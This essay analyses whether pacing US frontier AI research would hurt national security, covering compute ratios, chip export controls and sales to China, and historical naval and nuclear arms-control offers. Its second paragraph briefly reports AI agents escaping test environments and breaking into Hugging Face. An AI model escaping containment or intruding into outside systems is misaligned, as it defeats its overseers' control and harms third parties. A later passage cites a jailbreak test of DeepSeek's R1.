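Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would be bad for American national security. Pacing could mean, for example, that laboratories cap the compute they use for frontier research while still deploying AI to users.

Pacing might not slow progress at all. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace could plausibly have avoided some of this, but the evidence comes from one company over one summer, and nobody has shown that its rivals had fewer accidents because they were slower.

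Parrack adds that the American lead is partly an illusion as long as China can steal model weights or copy algorithms, and that pacing would give laboratories time to improve their security. This helps only if they use the time, because a laboratory that slowed down without improving its security would let China follow more closely by stealing its work.

The main argument is that more compute speeds up AI research. More chips allow more experiments at once, and as AI systems become able to do research themselves, more chips also let a laboratory run more of them as researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. An American laboratory that had used up some of its lead could then match the Chinese pace with a fraction of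 its compute. Or it could extend its lead by using twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival, and put the rest into safety and security.

Compute is also needed to run finished models. Parrack reasons that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, in its economy and if necessary its armed forces. The advantage could be even larger if the United States only matched China's research compute. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research. The United States, with 9 units, could use the same amount for research and have 8.5 left for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

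Nine times as many workers would not necessarily do nine times as much good, because the most valuable jobs get done first. In cyber conflict, which Parrack has partly in mind, an attacker may need to find only one weakness, so outnumbering attackers does not guarantee safety. Some of the American chips in Parrack's total also already serve foreign customers or run Chinese models. Still, this part of the argument does not depend on how quickly compute speeds up research, which is the most uncertain part of the overall argument.

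### Diminishing returns

The estimate that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed already allows for diminishing returns. It is close to Gan's square-root rule, which nobody has shown to be right. The table shows the results if speed grows with compute to the power of 0.3, 0.5 (the square root) or 0.7.

| Power | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Speed with 9 times the compute | Share of research compute a laboratory keeps if it halves its speed |
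|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 3 times | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.7 times | 37% |

Critics of the compute argument can point to the top row, where even a ninefold advantage less than doubles the speed of research. A leader that fell behind could not rely on its chips to recover quickly. But steep diminishing returns also mean that a laboratory loses less speed when it holds chips back from research. In the top row, it could move 90 percent of its research compute to customers and safety work and still advance at half its former speed, so a government that wanted a real slowdown would need a very strict cap.

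The square-root rule also limits how far an American laboratory could slow down without becoming slower than its Chinese rival. With 3.5 times the compute, it could cut its speed by a little under half. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that goes to capability research, using the example of a company that devotes 64 percent to it. If both laboratories began at 64 percent and only the American one accepted a cap, a cap of about 18 percent would give them equal research compute. At 15 percent, the level for which Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of about a year, the American laboratory would be roughly 10 percent slower than the Chinese one.

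Parrack's more cautious option, in which the American laboratory uses twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival, corresponds to a cap of about 37 percent. The American laboratory would still research 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one, and its own pace would fall by only a quarter. On these numbers, it could slow down while its lead grows, but the slowdown would have to be mild.

Returns to compute may diminish less for a leader than for a follower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower with smaller training runs would gain less from copying such a technique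 than the leader did. However, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that scarcity has pushed Chinese laboratories to get more from each chip.

### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections to the argument.

**China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** Epoch AI estimates that China had 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, half of which is about 930,000. OpenAI was then using about 1.7 million, roughly half of it for research and training. A Chinese project with half the country's chips would therefore have had slightly more research compute than OpenAI, and pooling would have erased the typical American laboratory's advantage. Parrack's figures imply that each leading American laboratory could match such a project with a small fraction of its own compute, but Epoch's numbers do not support this.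 American companies have bought chips quickly since the end of 2025, so the comparison has probably moved in their favour.

Pooling would be hard, though. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the share of the world's advanced compute held by DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, at barely 1 percent, so a national project would have to take most of its chips from other owners. It would also have to make Huawei and Nvidia chips work together. CSIS thinks China could already gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs, and could perhaps keep up as those grow to a million chips, but not once they need several million. It is unclear whether Beijing wants to try. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for AI as capable as humans in general. An American slowdown might change their minds by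 giving China a chance to take the lead.

The United States could respond by pooling its compute too, which would make its national total the relevant figure, but it would have to notice in time. CSIS warns that the United States might not learn of a major Chinese advance until one to two years later, when a lead of six to nine months would already be gone.

**Export controls might fail while America is slowing down.** This is the most serious of the three objections, because the argument relies on the compute advantage to make up for a smaller lead in capability. McGuire calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Under the square-root rule, quadrupling China's compute would double its research speed. If an American laboratory's compute advantage fell from 3.5 times to 2 times, the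 amount it could slow down before its rival became faster would fall from almost half to about 30 percent.

Pacing doesn't cause export controls to fail, and if they failed, a racing America would lose some of its advantage too. But it would keep the capability it had gained in the meantime. So a leader that intends to slow down has more reason than a racing one to secure control of its chips first, and to speed up again if the compute ratio falls.

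**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Estimates of the lead range from three to nine months, so a leader that thought it had nine months but had only three could fall behind before it realised. But Parrack's figures suggest that an American laboratory level with its rival could return to full speed and, at 1.9 times the rival's pace, rebuild a six-month lead in just under seven months.

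That calculation assumes the rival copies nothing. If American laboratories really researched 1.9 times as fast and ideas never spread, their lead would grow by almost 11 months every year. It hasn't, so diffusion or more efficient use of chips must have made up most of the difference. The 1.9 figure also applies only when both sides have equally capable AI. If China moved ahead, it would have better AI systems to do research on its chips, and if those sped up its work enough, America could not catch up by spending more. A short slowdown carries little risk of this. Abu Baker proposes a pause of about a month, which even the smallest estimate of the lead would cover.

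### Does a pause use up the lead?

Parrack writes of America having "burned some of its lead", which suggests that each month of slowing down permanently shrinks the lead. That is true if a laboratory that pauses must later resume from where it stopped, but not if it can quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and stops for six months. The table shows its lead soon after it restarts, in months of the follower's normal progress. In the last column, the follower advances at half its usual speed because the leader produces nothing new to copy.

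| When it restarts, the leader | Follower keeps its usual speed | Follower slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes from where it stopped | 2 months | 5 months |
| Jumps back to its old trend | 8 months | 11 months |

A jump is most likely if capability depends mainly on hardware. A leader that stops research but keeps buying chips will restart with far more of them, and could go straight to the larger model it would have trained anyway. Scale-dependent algorithms would add to the jump, because techniques the leader knew before the pause would yield more on bigger machines. The kind of pacing Parrack describes favours a jump, since the company still serves customers and has the revenue to keep building data centres.

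The argument that a laboratory would resume from the same point after a pause depends on how much progress comes from experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a small part of research compute. Most of the rest goes to finding out what to train and how, and a laboratory learns neither while this work is paused. Some experiments also depend on earlier results, so a laboratory cannot fit six months of them into a week, however many chips it has.

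Gan's model falls between the two. The leader resumes where it stopped but works faster, because its stock of chips has grown during the pause. Research capacity doubles every year in the model, so after a 36-month pause the leader needs only 3.6 months to do work that would have taken 18 months at the start. It finishes about 22 months later than it would have without a pause, recovering 14 of the 36 months. A 12-month pause delays the finish by only about 5 months.

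A pause would still be risky even if the leader could make a full jump afterwards. The follower might catch up before the leader restarted, and a rival that needed only a temporary lead could use it then. The jump would also reduce the pause's safety benefit, because after six more months of safety research, the leader would pass through several stages of capability quickly, with little time to study each one. Restarting slowly would be better for safety, but the leader would still want the ability to restart fast for security, even if it never used it.

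The middle case in Gan's model is more plausible than either extreme, because AI progress needs both chips and experiments. In that case, a pause uses up part of the lead, but a smaller part if the leader keeps adding chips and the follower depends on copying. This supports Parrack's conclusion for a leader that keeps its compute advantage. A leader that shared chips would lose more of its lead during a pause, because it would restart with fewer chips and face a follower less dependent on copying.

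### Measurements that would change the answer

It would be especially useful to know how much of Chinese progress comes from American models, and this may soon become clearer. According to 祁, American companies are now trying to limit this diffusion, which forces companies trying to catch up to rely more on their own models, compute and training methods. If Chinese models fall further behind as copying becomes harder, slowing American development would also slow China's, and the lead would last longer than its length in months suggests. If Chinese models keep pace, a leader that stopped would lose nearly a month of its lead for every month it stopped.

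祁 suspects that the recent American gains also come from AI helping to build its own successors. CNAS (2025), a US think tank report, had predicted in July 2025 that compute advantages would reinforce themselves and the capability gap should widen. If they are right, research speed may come to depend more heavily on compute, as in the bottom row of the table on diminishing returns. The American compute advantage would then matter more than Parrack assumes, and the US would lose more by giving up chips.

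Laboratories could settle much of this from their own records, which show how research slowed when chips were short and sped up when new data centres opened. OpenAI also knows whether its models returned to their earlier trend after its forced pauses in 2026, which is the closest thing to a direct test of the jump. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. These disclosures would show how much research compute an American laboratory could give up before a particular Chinese rival matched it.

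The most useful measure of China's compute is the amount available to its largest single project, including rented chips. A national ratio of 9 to 1 is reassuring if that project has a few percent of China's chips, but if it has half, an American laboratory that slowed down could fall behind within months.

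## The record of US chip controls and chip sales to China

In October 2022, the United States began keeping its best AI chips from China while selling it weaker ones. It later banned the weaker chips, allowed them again, and then offered better ones. This record is the closest thing to a real test of whether a leader should keep or share its compute advantage, but Chinese companies found ways around the controls and the Chinese government blocked the largest sales, so neither policy was cleanly tested.

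### The first controls and the H20

Before 2022, American governments generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies and let companies sell it older products. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the aim was now to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to AI Frontiers. The administration set a fixed limit on the performance of the chips China could buy, and later lowered it.

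Nvidia kept selling to China by designing chips that stayed within the limit. It introduced the H20 in late 2023 in response to the tighter rules, according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China. The H20 had too little processing power to train large models well, but its memory made it good for inference.

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20. In July it promised to grant the licences, four days after President Trump met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that Nvidia had dropped China from its sales forecast, after a quarter in which it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers.

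### The H200 offer

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details. The bureau, which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, had refused licences for such chips by default and would now judge each application on its merits. The seller must show that the sale will not delay chip deliveries to American customers, and that the buyer will prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample before export.

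The bureau also capped the volume of exports. For each chip, the total processing power a seller exports to China may not exceed half the total it has shipped to customers in the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the 25 percent charge works indirectly. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the chips come from factories abroad and must enter the United States for testing on their way to China, when they presumably incur a 25 percent import tariff.

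The cap applies to each chip model separately and counts every unit the seller has shipped in America since launch, so it does not limit China's total compute. AI Frontiers estimates that it could allow 2 million H200s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 2 million would have more than doubled the 1.9 million H100 equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures.

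China's position on H200 imports was unclear at first. In January, the Chinese government reportedly told companies it would approve them only in special cases such as university research. Reuters reported the same month that China had agreed to take several hundred thousand of the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May, Washington had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. But The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that no chips had shipped, because Beijing had told companies to pause their orders.

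If ten buyers had each bought the maximum, China's stock would have grown by 750,000 chips, or about 40 percent. In August and again in November, Nvidia still assumed it would earn no revenue from selling data-centre chips to China in its next quarter.

### Megaspeed and rented chips

While legal sales stalled, Chinese companies obtained American computing power in other ways. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The export rules covered chip sales, but renting chips remotely was generally legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the US government might have left this route open on purpose, because renting let it see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and gave it access it could withdraw later.

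Chips also reached China through smuggling. In November 2026, the Justice Department was criminally investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The Commerce Department had also been looking into the company. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months.

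The case became a scandal when leaks revealed that Huang had had an affair with a Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. Hours later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its entity list, which bars them from buying advanced American chips without a licence. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not say any diversion had taken place, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the reports about the delay are accurate, the main seller of the chips slowed enforcement of the limits on selling them. A government that decides to keep its compute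 advantage may therefore have to overcome resistance from its own industry as well as foreign smuggling.

A week before the listing, the government also restricted renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

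- **Data centres with Chinese customers:** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is equal to about 760 H200s. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites.
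- **Countries with a high risk of diversion:** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- **Existing services:** Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to obtain a licence.

The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect, and it may leave a large gap. It covers exports and transfers abroad, but the Carnegie Endowment noted in May that a sale to an American company operating in the United States is not an export, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips in American data centres.

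### The case for selling

Supporters of chip sales argue that American companies can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. Supporters also expect sales to make China dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision to allow H20 sales would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, likewise said that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

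A third argument is that Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia will buy less from Huawei, which will then have less money and experience to improve its chips. Finally, sales might win China's goodwill or a specific concession. This argument is the closest to the case for sharing compute as a step towards an AI agreement, although American officials who defended the sales talked about trade and market share.

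### The case for withholding

Anthropic has published the fullest arguments against chip sales to China. Six days before Trump announced the H200 sales, the company's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor the United States could control. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he urged the government not to sell H200s. He argued that China wants to become independent of other countries while making them dependent on it, so it will buy American chips only until it can do without them.

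Chhabra also wanted stricter controls on chipmaking machines, which are harder to replace than chips. A country can stockpile or smuggle in chips, but they eventually wear out. It can keep making more if it has a full set of machines.

*2028*, Anthropic's paper of May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes foreign data centres to Chinese laboratories and prevents distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. Anthropic expects this lead to give democracies time to set rules for AI and the leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects a contest this close to reduce caution.

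Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they are weaker evidence about loss of control, which depends on what a developer does with much more capable systems.

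The paper's claim about cooperation is less well supported. Anthropic says prospects for safety talks are best when the United States has a large lead, but it gives no example of a lead producing such cooperation. In the models discussed earlier, a longer lead can give both sides time to respond to cheating, but it can also leave the follower with too little to gain from signing an agreement. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic forecasts could have either effect.

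### What the sales bought

Nvidia has grown quickly without the Chinese market. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was twice that of a year earlier. Sales to China would have added revenue, but losing that market hasn't left Nvidia short of research funds. The government also earns nothing from its 25 percent share while no chips ship.

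The dependence argument looks stronger for Chinese companies than for the Chinese state. Companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which suggests they still preferred Nvidia's chips or could not get enough of Huawei's. Beijing stopped them from taking delivery. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that Lutnick said Beijing did so to protect its chip industry and avoid relying on America. By his account, China refused the chips partly to avoid the dependence that Washington hoped to create.

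Rhodium Group predicted much of this in July 2025. It noted that China's 2024 energy-efficiency rules technically barred the H20 when US rules still allowed Nvidia to sell it. Huawei was also reportedly developing software to let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on Huawei's. Rhodium expected China to keep supporting Huawei even if American chips were available, partly because the Trump administration seemed ready to allow sales of better chips as Chinese ones improved. Under such a policy, helping Huawei improve its chips would also give China access to better ones from Nvidia.

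The refusal is evidence that sharing compute does little to reassure a follower that fears domination if the leader can cut off the hardware. Chip sales have the same weakness if they depend on licences that Washington can revoke. The remote-access rule gave Beijing a new reason to worry. Chinese companies had relied on American chips in South-East Asia, and the rule gave their suppliers 90 days to get permission to continue.

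It is unclear whether the United States won any concessions by allowing chip sales. Lutnick suggested in July 2025 that it had allowed H20 sales again in return for rare-earth magnets, which factories need for motors and electronics. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be no such trade. Even if Lutnick was right, China gave up very little, because it had tightened its licensing of magnets during the same trade dispute and would only have been restoring supplies that the United States had recently been able to buy.

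Withholding chips has not brought cooperation either, and actions against Chinese chips have provoked retaliation. Rhodium reports that China restricted rare-earth licences after American officials declared that using Huawei's AI chips would violate US export controls. This supports the view that hostile measures reduce goodwill, but the declaration went further than withholding chips, because the United States was trying to stop people from buying a Chinese product.

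### Whether the controls slowed Chinese models

Chinese developers say that a shortage of chips holds them back. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Feith says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described access to chips as a major constraint. The orders for H200s suggest that these complaints are sincere, although companies that are behind have a reason to blame a shortage.

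Chips last for several years, so a ban on selling them takes effect slowly, as old chips wear out and American companies buy newer ones. Sceptics of the controls often cite DeepSeek's R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models when it appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy legally. AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek's 2025 models were probably trained partly on chips imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023.

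R1 was therefore too early to show what the controls could do. More recent models don't show this either, because their developers had access to rented chips and probably to smuggled ones. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The performance of Chinese models since 2022 shows what Chinese laboratories can do under controls with large loopholes, but not what they could do under strict controls or none.

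The controls probably slowed Chinese models, since more compute would have allowed more experiments and larger training runs, but the size of the effect is much harder to estimate. An American lead of three to nine months is the net result of fewer chips in China, which widens the lead, and copying from America, which narrows it. Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead assumes that the United States restricts both compute and copying. In Gan's model, limiting copying held the follower back more than limiting its hardware did, so chip controls alone might achieve much less than Anthropic hopes.

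### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Rhodium Group writes that the October 2022 shift in US chip controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* agrees but accepts that the controls bought the United States time. Anthropic replies that China's main programmes to build a chip industry began years before the controls. These claims are compatible, because China already wanted its own chips and the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips while they were still inferior.

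China's AI chip output has fallen far short of its ambitions. Huawei produces only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, which had shipped over 3.6 million chips of its newest generation by July 2025. Huawei's early sales also made Chinese factories look more capable than they were, because its AI chips used silicon from TSMC in Taiwan. Rhodium says two little-known Chinese design companies, Sophgo and PowerAir, obtained this silicon for Huawei. The TSMC silicon is one reason estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ so widely.

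Limits on chip sales seem to have increased demand for Huawei's products, while limits on chipmaking machines seem to have made it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. A leading power that wanted to withhold chips without creating a rival industry would therefore need to control the machines at least as tightly as the chips. American allies make many of these machines, and Chhabra complained that the Biden administration's efforts with those allies did not go far or fast enough to prevent stockpiling.

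Offering H200s to China did not reverse the effect on Chinese policy. Rhodium argued in 2025 that trying to keep China dependent on American technology might have worked before October 2022 but no longer would. If so, a leader that withholds chips now cannot count on using them as a reward later, because the follower may have decided by then to manage without them.

### Rhodium's two paths to 2030

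Rhodium's December 2026 analysis estimates how the compute gap between the United States and China would change on two paths, a transactional one that shares more compute and a strict one that withholds more. It measures the gap by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. On the transactional path, Trump treats compute as part of a wider bargain with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. On the strict path, the United States blocks chip smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

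In 2027, the American advantage is 7 to 1 on the transactional path and 12 to 1 on the strict one. In 2030, the advantage depends heavily on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

| US compute advantage in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional path | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict path | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls produce a larger gap in both columns. Under the square-root rule from the last section, an advantage of 17 to 1 would make American research about four times as fast as Chinese research, while an advantage of 3 to 1 would make it 1.7 times as fast.

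Supporters of sales could object that strict controls make China's production grow fast, while the transactional path keeps growth slow. Even if they are completely right, the American advantage in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy (the bottom right and top left of the table), and strict controls give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. If policy has less influence on Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States with the larger advantage.

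The ratio leaves out an advantage of renting, which is that America could switch off many of the chips China would be using on the transactional path. On the strict path, China would own nearly all of its compute. Even if the ratio were the same on both paths, a leader that needed to stop a breakout might prefer the transactional one. China would presumably prefer to own its compute, and its conduct over the H200 suggests that it would keep building its own chips on either path. A large chip industry of its own would also leave China better placed after 2030, which the table does not show.

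Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two paths is more likely than either one. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers to prevent a firm commitment, while China continues towards self-reliance. It also thinks both paths require action against smuggling and unregulated renting. A government can't limit a rival's compute by controlling sales if the rival can get more by smuggling chips or renting them.

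### Tying sales to a ratio

AI Frontiers proposes a compromise, allowing sales while protecting most of the American advantage. The United States would approve only chips that perform no better than those China can already make in commercial quantities. It would also limit the number sold so that America kept perhaps eight or nine times as much compute as China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has suggested a stricter rule, stopping sales whenever America had less than ten times China's compute.

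Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. Over the next year, American companies install another 60 and China makes 2 itself, bringing the totals to 150 and 12. A target of 9 to 1 would let China have 16.7 units in all, so American companies could sell it 4.7. Moolenaar's rule would allow 3. But if China also had 5 uncounted smuggled units, the true ratio would already be below 9 to 1, and neither rule should allow any sales.

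Errors this large are realistic. At the end of 2025, the American advantage was 11 to 1 under the low estimate of smuggling and 9 to 1 under the middle estimate. Moolenaar's rule would have allowed sales at 11 to 1 but banned them at 9 to 1. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio every year, but AI Frontiers doubts that they are suited to this kind of commercial research. A mistake could affect a year of sales and persist for as long as the chips last. AI Frontiers suggests choosing a cautious ratio if the greater danger is selling too much.

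Under the limit on quality, Beijing may also refuse the chips. AI Frontiers calculates that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the best Chinese chip. If Beijing rejected the H200 to protect Huawei, it has even less reason to accept American chips that are no better than Huawei's. It might still accept them if Huawei could not make enough, but it could stop once the shortage ended.

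A minimum ratio would be more useful to a leader that wanted to slow down. Parrack's argument for pacing depends on America keeping roughly its present compute advantage, and a rule that stopped sales when the ratio fell below the minimum would help preserve it. The current cap of half of American sales doesn't protect that advantage, because it isn't based on how much compute China already has.

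### Other disputes at the same time

The history since 2022 can't show whether withholding chips or selling them made China more willing to discuss limits on AI, because each change in US chip policy coincided with other events that could have affected relations between the two countries.

| Date | Change in US chip policy | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | China had held large military exercises around Taiwan two months earlier |
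| April 2025 | H20 ban | US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 125 percent, and China restricted seven rare earths |
| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | The two sides were negotiating over rare-earth magnets |
| December 2025 | H200 offer | The two countries had agreed a trade truce a few weeks earlier |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule and Megaspeed listing | The Democrats had won Congress, and Trump was about to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping |

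The US government sent Nvidia the letter banning H20 sales to China on the same day that it raised tariffs to 125 percent, so nobody can say how much of China's anger was about chips. Trump administration officials later said they had always meant the ban as something to bargain with. If China suspected this at the time, it would have treated the ban as a move in a trade negotiation and learned little from it about American intentions on AI.

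Taiwan makes most of the chips in dispute, so China may see American chip policy as part of a struggle over the island. A concession on either issue could look too small without a concession on the other.

American policy was also rarely consistent enough for China to respond to it as a single strategy. Rhodium found that in the summer of 2025 the administration was preparing new restrictions on foreign chip factories in China while allowing H20 sales to resume. A Chinese official trying to judge whether America wanted cooperation could have found evidence either way.

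In these episodes, the United States never offered chips in return for limits on AI development. It asked for money, market share and perhaps magnets. China refused the H200, a commercial offer that threatened its own chip industry, but it might respond differently to an offer of compute under a treaty that also restrained the United States.

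## Historical cases of leaders who offered to share or to stop

Four times in the twentieth century, the United States offered to share an important technology with other countries or to stop building it. In 1921 it proposed that the naval powers stop building battleships, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. From the 1950s it helped other countries with civilian nuclear power, and later asked them to give up nuclear weapons in return. In the 1980s it offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles. Only the naval and civilian nuclear offers led to treaties.

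### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships. Britain still had the strongest fleet. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) reports a Japanese estimate that it was 47 percent stronger than the American one. But the United States had the greater capacity to build ships, since it had the largest economy and a building programme that threatened to overtake Britain.

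Japan and Britain feared a naval race they could not afford. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took almost a third of national spending. The British economy shrank by nearly 10 percent in 1921, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George worried that a race might end in war with America.

On November 12, 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, surprised the other delegations with a list of ships to scrap. The plan, set out in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), would stop all construction of capital ships for at least ten years. The United States would abandon 15 unfinished ships, on which it had already spent over $330 million. It would also scrap 15 older ships, by The Spectator's (1921) count.

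| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing strength, by Japan's estimate (US = 100) | 100 | 147 | 70.5 |
| Tonnage to scrap or abandon under Hughes's plan | 846,000 | 583,000 | 449,000 |
| Long-term ceiling under Hughes's plan (tons) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

The United States would give up the most. All three navies would reduce their fleets to the listed ships within three months of an agreement, so none would have to disarm first and hope the others followed.

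Japan objected to the ratio. Its planners thought they needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and American planners broadly agreed, which is why they insisted on 60. Japan accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their forts and bases in the region, which left Japan's navy dominant in its own waters. Hughes gave up little by promising this, because he expected Congress to refuse to fund the bases anyway. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that the chief Japanese delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet.

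Anthropic's case for negotiating from a large lead lacked an example like the naval treaty. Harding told a journalist privately that the United States would race if the others refused, and both governments believed it could win. The threat may have been weaker than it looked, since Congress had voted overwhelmingly for talks to cut naval spending. The United States also shared nothing with its rivals, but kept its greater capacity to build and agreed not to use it.

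The treaty suppressed competition in capital ships until the mid-1930s, although the powers soon began a new race in cruisers, which it did not limit. Japan accepted a lower ratio for more than a decade, though many of its officers resented it. As militarists gained power in Tokyo, Japan abandoned the limits and secretly built the most powerful battleships in the world.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was three years from its first test. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. The Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that their report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment to enforce the rules.

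Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it stricter. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that he added fixed penalties for violations and wanted to stop countries from using their UN veto to escape them. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs last, once the controls were working.

This order put most of the risk on the follower. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have lost months or years of work and revealed where its facilities were, while the United States would have lost little. The Soviet government proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterwards.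 The American government refused. It had rapidly demobilised its conventional forces and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote in December 1946, and both countries continued their weapons programmes.

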